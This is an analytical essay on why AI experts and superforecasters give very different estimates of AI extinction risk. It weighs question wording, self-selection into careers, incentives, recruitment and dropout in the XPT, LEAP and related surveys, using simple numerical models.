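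In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same format, so wording could have created the gap only by affecting the two groups differently. This is possible, since superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. If wording doubled the experts' median, as it did in Grace's survey, and left the superforecasters' unchanged, it would account for about a third of the XPT gap on a logarithmic scale. The same doubling would account for about a seventh of the gap in the 2023 collaboration, where the medians were 20% and 0.12%. A third is probably too high for the XPT, because its participants had months to notice a misleading question. But if experts were as easily swayed by wording as the public, wording could account for the whole gap.

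The size of the XPT gap is also uncertain because only 29 AI experts answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 95% confidence intervals for the XPT medians, which show how much they could vary with a different draw of similar people. The interval runs from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than eight. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap as a whole, because the XPT's other experts also gave higher estimates of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. The median was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among general existential-risk specialists, and both groups' intervals lie entirely above the superforecasters'.

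People may turn the same vague feeling into different numbers, and months of debate might not change that, because they would be debating AI rather than how they use numbers. But the disagreement also appears in answers that involve no small probabilities. When the 2023 collaboration asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Grace's survey shows that wording can shift dates by decades, but these two groups answered the same question and their medians were four centuries apart.

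## How the groups are selected

The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed before exchanging any arguments. One reason may be that people had sorted themselves into the two groups by what they already believed. This can happen when people choose a career, when organisers recruit a panel, and when some members drop out.

A simple model shows how much career choice alone could make groups differ in their views on AI risk. Suppose each of 1,000 people holds one of three credences in extinction from AI, and those with higher credences are more likely to work on AI risk.

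| Credence | People | Chance of joining the field | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 700 | 1% | 7 | 693 |
| 3% | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 20% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

The field's 37 members have a median credence of 20%, while the other 963 people have a median of 0.3%. Anyone who surveyed the two groups would find a 67-fold difference, although nobody has changed their mind.

Comparing medians makes the sorting look stronger than it is. The average credence is 11.7% in the field and 2.5% outside it, less than five times as high. Because there are only three possible credences, a small change in who joins can also make the median jump. If 15% of the most worried people joined instead of 20%, the field's median would be 3%, ten times the outsiders' median and close to the ratio in the XPT.

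Joining rates change the make-up of a group the way a Bayes factor changes the odds on a claim. In the whole population, one person puts the risk at 20% for every seven who put it at 0.3%. The worried person is 20 times as likely to join the field, so the ratio there is 20 to 7.

Weak sorting can create a large gap between the field and everyone else if opinions already vary widely, as they did in the XPT. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants' forecasts of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. Suppose the views of people choosing a career vary as much, and the logarithms of their odds follow a bell curve. If each tenfold increase in a person's odds makes them a third more likely to join the field, the field's median odds will be eight times everyone else's. If the logarithms varied half as much, each tenfold increase would have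 to make a person about three times as likely to join to produce the same gap. Nobody has measured the real joining rates, but neither figure seems implausible.

### Who becomes an expert or a forecaster

Sorting by worry could also affect the forecasters, since those who become alarmed about AI may give up general forecasting to work on safety. But departures usually change a large group much less than arrivals change a small one. In the model, the people outside the field have a median of 0.3%, the same as the whole population before anyone joined the field. Many people would have to leave a group to lower its median from 3% to 0.3%. If 400 of its 1,000 members already gave an estimate of 0.3%, more than 200 of the other 600 would have to leave. That seems unlikely for superforecasters, many of whom forecast alongside another job and could worry about AI without giving up forecasting.

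How people become superforecasters may matter more. They qualify through tournaments or through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Such contests can reward skepticism about dramatic events even when it is excessive. Suppose a tournament has 100 independent questions about dramatic events, each with a true probability of 5%. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 2%. The second gets the better Brier score if three or fewer of the events happen, which has about a 26% chance.

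Over many tournaments, the forecaster who says 5% will come out ahead. But people who qualify in the same tournament have faced the same events, so a run of years with few disasters would favour those who said closer to 2%. The selected group would then share a tendency to guess low because of luck. How far this happened to the real superforecasters is unknown, and most of their questions were not about rare disasters.

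AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose AGI research. In a collection of past predictions, the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. People outside the field expected it later still, although the samples of outsiders were small. AGI and other AI researchers made 29 of the collection's 41 predictions dating from 2000 or later, so an average of all the predictions would lean towards early dates.

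AI Impacts treats the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, because expertise could account for some or all of them. An AGI researcher may expect early success because of something they know. Forecasts of fast progress were also more accurate on the XPT's AI questions, so people who entered the field because they expected fast progress may have been right.

More recent data support only part of this argument. If optimists went into AI research, LEAP's computer scientists should expect faster progress than its economists, but the panel's professional groups barely differ. The economists are a weak comparison, though, because many of them also chose to study AI or new technology. The panel's experts did expect faster progress than the public. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with the public's 50%.

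Carelessness probably doesn't explain why the public expects less AI progress than experts do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares the half of its public sample that had been more accurate on 24 earlier questions with the less accurate half. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of forecasts, more on 22%, and was indistinguishable from the other half on the rest. Experts may instead expect more progress because they know more about AI, or because people who already expected more became experts.

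People who expect powerful AI soon can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Someone who thinks it will arrive within ten years and probably go well has a reason to build it. Someone who expects it just as soon but thinks it may kill everyone has a reason to work on safety, and perhaps to refuse to build it. Career choice would then lower the average risk estimate among builders and raise it among safety researchers. If every builder on a panel put the risk at 1% and every safety researcher put it at 20%, the panel's median would be 1% with 60 builders and 40 safety researchers, and 20% with the numbers reversed.

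### Whether incentives keep experts worried

When the XPT's results came out, one critic argued that the money and status of people who work on AI safety depend on the danger being large. Superforecasters don't depend on it in the same way. This incentive would differ from selection because it would change what people believe, or say they believe, after they join the field.

Other readers replied that anyone who wanted to be rich or famous would have many better options than AI safety. They also pointed out that the same reasoning applies to staff at AI companies, who have a motive to play the danger down because their employers profit if the public thinks their products are safe. The argument would discredit climate scientists and specialists in nuclear war just as easily.

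Superforecasters have incentives too. Their reputations depend on their record of accuracy, and forecasting a high probability of human extinction could make them look foolish for decades before anyone found out whether the forecast was reasonable.

The XPT provides a better test than these exchanges. Its specialists in nuclear and biological risks had no career stake in AI being dangerous, yet their median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%, five times the superforecasters' figure. The AI experts' median was 3%, so an incentive specific to working on AI could have raised their median by a factor of about 1.5 at most. A broader incentive to find the world dangerous, shared by everyone who studies catastrophes, could have had a larger effect. So could selection, since people who think the world is fragile may choose such work.

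Tracking people's views over time could help to separate the effects of incentives and selection. If incentives matter, people should become more worried after taking a job in AI safety and less worried after leaving it. If selection matters, they should already have been worried when they applied.

### Recruiting the XPT

To find experts, the organisers of the XPT wrote to university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people replied. Two analysts judged each applicant's publications and work history, a third settled their disagreements, and the organisers offered places to the applicants with the most expertise. Of the 80 experts they chose, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

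Open advertising reaches people who already follow the subject. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists. The organisers asked applicants to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. They have said they selected for expertise, and nothing suggests that they used these answers to choose worried people. But someone who thought the topic was silly had little reason to apply.

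The two groups had very different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Suppose that people who had been to a meetup gave an average risk of 10%, whichever group they were in, and that everyone else gave 1%. The experts would then average 4.8% and the superforecasters 1.8%, a ratio of 2.6. Even if everyone who had never attended gave zero, the ratio would be only 4.7 (42% attendance divided by 9%). The XPT's medians differed by a factor of eight. Meetup attendance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although medians and averages can behave differently, and attendance among the AI experts may have been higher than 42%. Where attendance does predict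 worry, it may also reflect something else, such as years of reading about AI risk.

Some participants doubted whether everyone in the other group was really a superforecaster. One participant who had signed up said they were not a superforecaster but believed the organisers had counted them as one. Someone in that participant's group thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant recalled forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and an estimate that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

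A few people's recollections don't show how common such answers were. A handful of absurd forecasts also has little effect on a median. If all seven people who gave AI extinction a probability of zero were superforecasters, removing them would move the middle of that group by only three or four places out of 88. If some ordinary members of the public got in by mistake, they would probably have raised the group's estimates. Members of the public who answer in percentages give a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause, compared with the superforecasters' 1%.

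Choosing different forecasters could also have narrowed the gap. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, has published much higher estimates of AI risk than the XPT's superforecasters gave. Members of such a team choose each other and often share a social circle, so their agreement may also reflect selection. Still, Samotsvety's example suggests that good forecasters do not necessarily give low estimates.

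### Who stayed to the end

According to one reader of the organisers' report, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out of the XPT. Busy scientists rarely spend months answering 59 forecasting questions, but superforecasters already do something similar for pleasure. One participant who finished said they did so because they had promised to, wanted more forecasting in the world, and wanted the money.

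Dropout can shift a median without anyone changing their mind. If 30 experts are split evenly between estimates of 1%, 3% and 10%, the median is 3%. If eight of the least worried, five from the middle and two of the most worried then leave, the median of the remaining 15 is 10%.

The XPT's final medians seem to include most of the people who left. The extinction figure uses answers from 29 AI experts, and the organisers had recruited 32. Either most of the dropouts had already given an answer, or the 51% includes people outside the 80.

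If early answers stayed in the final medians, dropout would have hidden some of the debate's effect. Suppose 15 of the 29 experts had answered 5% and then left, and the other 14 had stayed and all lowered their forecasts to 1%. The median would still be 5%, even though the sceptics had persuaded everyone who stayed. The real case was less extreme, since some of the AI experts lowered their forecasts and the median was below 5%. But Karger and colleagues' finding that neither side materially moved the other would be more informative if it covered only people who took part in the whole debate.

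Dropout does not seem to have created the gap. About a quarter of the AI experts did not answer the follow-up questions after the tournament, yet the ratio between the two groups' medians barely changed. Both medians fell. In both groups, the people who kept answering may have been less worried than those who stopped, or some may have revised their views.

### Panels chosen for their views

The organisers of the 2023 collaboration chose sceptics with risk estimates below 1% and expected the concerned participants to be above 10%, so the design called for at least a tenfold gap. Surveys of a movement's leaders select for one side only. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. In Grace's 2023 survey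 of AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The surveys used different definitions and were more than two years apart, but the summit's guests also belonged to a community that had invited them because of their concern.

Such a group can agree closely even though each member is very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. His range covers 168 years, while the middle half of the summit's central estimates covers about five. The five-year spread is therefore a poor measure of how much is known about AGI.

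### How LEAP found its experts

LEAP's organisers started with lists of people a government might consult. For computer science, they listed the most-cited AI researchers in several age groups, and researchers who wrote the best-rated papers at leading conferences. They found economists through citation rankings, an existing panel of prominent economists and conferences on AI. They chose industry staff who worked on leading models or at well-funded AI companies, and found policy researchers through think tanks. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

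The lists eventually held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. About 11% of the policy researchers took part, compared with 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 3.5% of the industry staff. The organisers also invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part.

This last difference shows at what stage most of the selection happens in each group. Superforecasters had already volunteered for forecasting tournaments and been selected for accuracy, so nearly all of them accepted another invitation. They also accepted lower pay. LEAP offered experts $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, although the typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the typical expert spent 44. Experts earned about four times as much per hour, but more than nine in ten of those on the lists did not take part.

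Invited experts could also recommend others, which added 172 invitations. The organisers required recommended experts to meet one of the panel's other criteria or have a minimum number of academic citations, but this excluded only seven of those who enrolled. People tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who often agree with them.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 14% of the people on the original lists had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who responded. People with such ties were therefore about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. The definition is broad and covers anyone whose employer had received funding from the movement or whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the original lists but only 8% of respondents.

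The organisers corrected for these differences by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented people, until the panel matched the lists in age, experience, ties to effective altruism, employment at a leading laboratory and several other respects. The correction made almost no difference. The median did not change for the typical question, and the largest shift among experts was 0.38 standard deviations.

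That is good evidence that effective altruists did not distort the panel's forecasts of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because the first three waves included no questions about it, and people with such ties may differ from others more about how dangerous AI is than about how fast it will progress. Suppose they put the risk at 10% and everyone else put it at 3%. At 28% of the panel, they would raise its average from 3% to 5%. Cutting their share to 14% would lower the average to 4%, a noticeable change but far smaller than the gap between the XPT's groups.

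Weighting also cannot correct for a difference the organisers did not measure. Suppose half of the invited people without such ties put the risk at 1% and the other half at 5%, and the worried half are twice as likely to accept. The participants' average will be 3.7% instead of 3%, and no adjustment for age or employer will reveal the error. Weighting cannot make up for an unrepresentative invitation list either. LEAP's policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and of Brookings, a general think tank. How worried the group looks depends on how many organisations of each kind the organisers put on the list.

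Weighting did change the results of another survey, of economists in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 26% of respondents had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those on the list. Weighting for experience and continent lowered the median forecast of annual US economic growth around 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4% to 3.5%. So weighting may matter for other panels even though it changed little in LEAP.

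The number of LEAP experts completing a survey also fell, by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% before the third. Between the second and third waves, the number of policy researchers fell by 7% and the number of economists by less than 2%. If this continued, the panel's medians would gradually reflect economists' views more, unless the organisers kept adjusting the weights.

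Differences in recruitment may help explain why LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the XPT's experts gave 12%. LEAP looked for prominent people and asked them to forecast, while the XPT advertised for people who wanted to spend months on existential risk. Many LEAP experts had spent their careers on other aspects of AI.

### Why selection alone does not explain persistence

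Selection can easily explain an initial gap, but it is harder to explain why the gap remains after debate. The 37 people who joined the field in the model have different beliefs from everyone else, but nothing in the model makes them slower to respond to evidence. If both groups saw evidence with a Bayes factor of 10, the worried members would go from 20% to 71% and the typical outsider from 0.3% to 2.9%. The ratio of their odds would stay the same, but everyone's estimate would have changed a lot. In the XPT and the 2023 collaboration, most people hardly changed their estimates. Either they found little strong evidence in the debates, or something about the groups made them less responsive to it.

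Selection gives each side a reason to ignore the other's opinion. An outsider who hears that most of the field puts the risk at 20% can answer that people with that view were the most likely to join, so she learns little from their consensus. People tend to apply this reasoning only to the other side, but it should also make both members of the field and superforecasters less impressed by how many of their own peers agree with them.

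The argument holds only to the extent that people joined for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If they studied AI closely, became worried and joined for that reason, their agreement reflects what they learned. Doctors who specialise in a disease probably thought it important before they chose it, but a patient would still be unwise to ignore them. How someone came to believe an argument also has no bearing on whether it is sound, so selection doesn't excuse ignoring the other side's reasons, even if it can excuse ignoring its numbers.

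Groups selected for their methods would be harder to bring to agreement. A superforecaster who earned the title by trusting past frequencies has good reason to keep trusting them, and may give little weight to a theoretical argument about machines that don't exist yet. A safety researcher may have entered the field because they found such arguments convincing. The two could assign different Bayes factors to the same material, and more of it would not bring them closer to agreement. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted long theoretical arguments, which fits this explanation but would also fit ordinary disagreement about those particular arguments.

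Temperament is another possibility. One reader of the XPT report suggested that an expert who agrees to months of seemingly unpaid work outside their field must be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that the same trait makes people accept arguments about extinction. This could explain why the experts began with higher estimates and why the superforecasters resisted unfamiliar arguments. But open-minded experts should also have been easy to persuade, so temperament does not explain well why their estimates stayed higher than the superforecasters'.

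The 2023 collaboration is the clearest case of selection for fixed views, because its sceptics had all kept their forecasts below 1% throughout the XPT's debate. No comparable filter applied to the concerned participants.

Over longer periods, selection can make a group look stubborn when its members are not. Suppose five of the 20 most worried people in the model's field change their minds and leave, and five outsiders become just as worried and take their places. Ten people have changed their minds, but the field still has 37 members and a median of 20%. Turnover like this could keep AI safety researchers and their critics disagreeing for decades. It can't explain the results of a tournament lasting a few months, where people who changed their minds stayed in the same group unless they dropped out.

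### What would show selection at work

The best evidence would come from asking people about AI risk before they choose a career and following them for several years. If future safety researchers were already more worried as students, selection would explain that part of the later gap. If the gap widened after they started work, that would point to learning, incentives or social pressure. Training programmes with more good applicants than places could help by picking among them at random. The applicants picked and those left out would start out equally worried on average, so a later difference between them would show the programme's effect.

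Existing panels could provide some answers sooner. The XPT's organisers had a form recording applicants' views on existential risk, and could use it to compare the views of people they accepted and people they rejected, and of people who finished and people who dropped out. LEAP could take a random sample of the people who ignored its invitation and offer them a larger fee to answer one question about catastrophe. If their answers resembled the panel's, non-response would matter little.

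The Forecasting Research Institute could also use the first-wave answers of people who later left LEAP to check whether the panel lost more optimists or more pessimists. If it repeated a question about catastrophe, it could run the same check on the forecasts that divide the groups most.

To find out whether selection explains why the disagreement persists, researchers would need to measure how readily people change their minds on subjects unrelated to AI. Before a debate about AI, they could give experts and superforecasters evidence of known strength on such subjects and record how much each person changed their estimates. If the people who updated least on those subjects also updated least on AI, temperament or method would be a good explanation. If both groups updated normally on everything except AI risk, the explanation would have to be the arguments about AI or what people had at stake.
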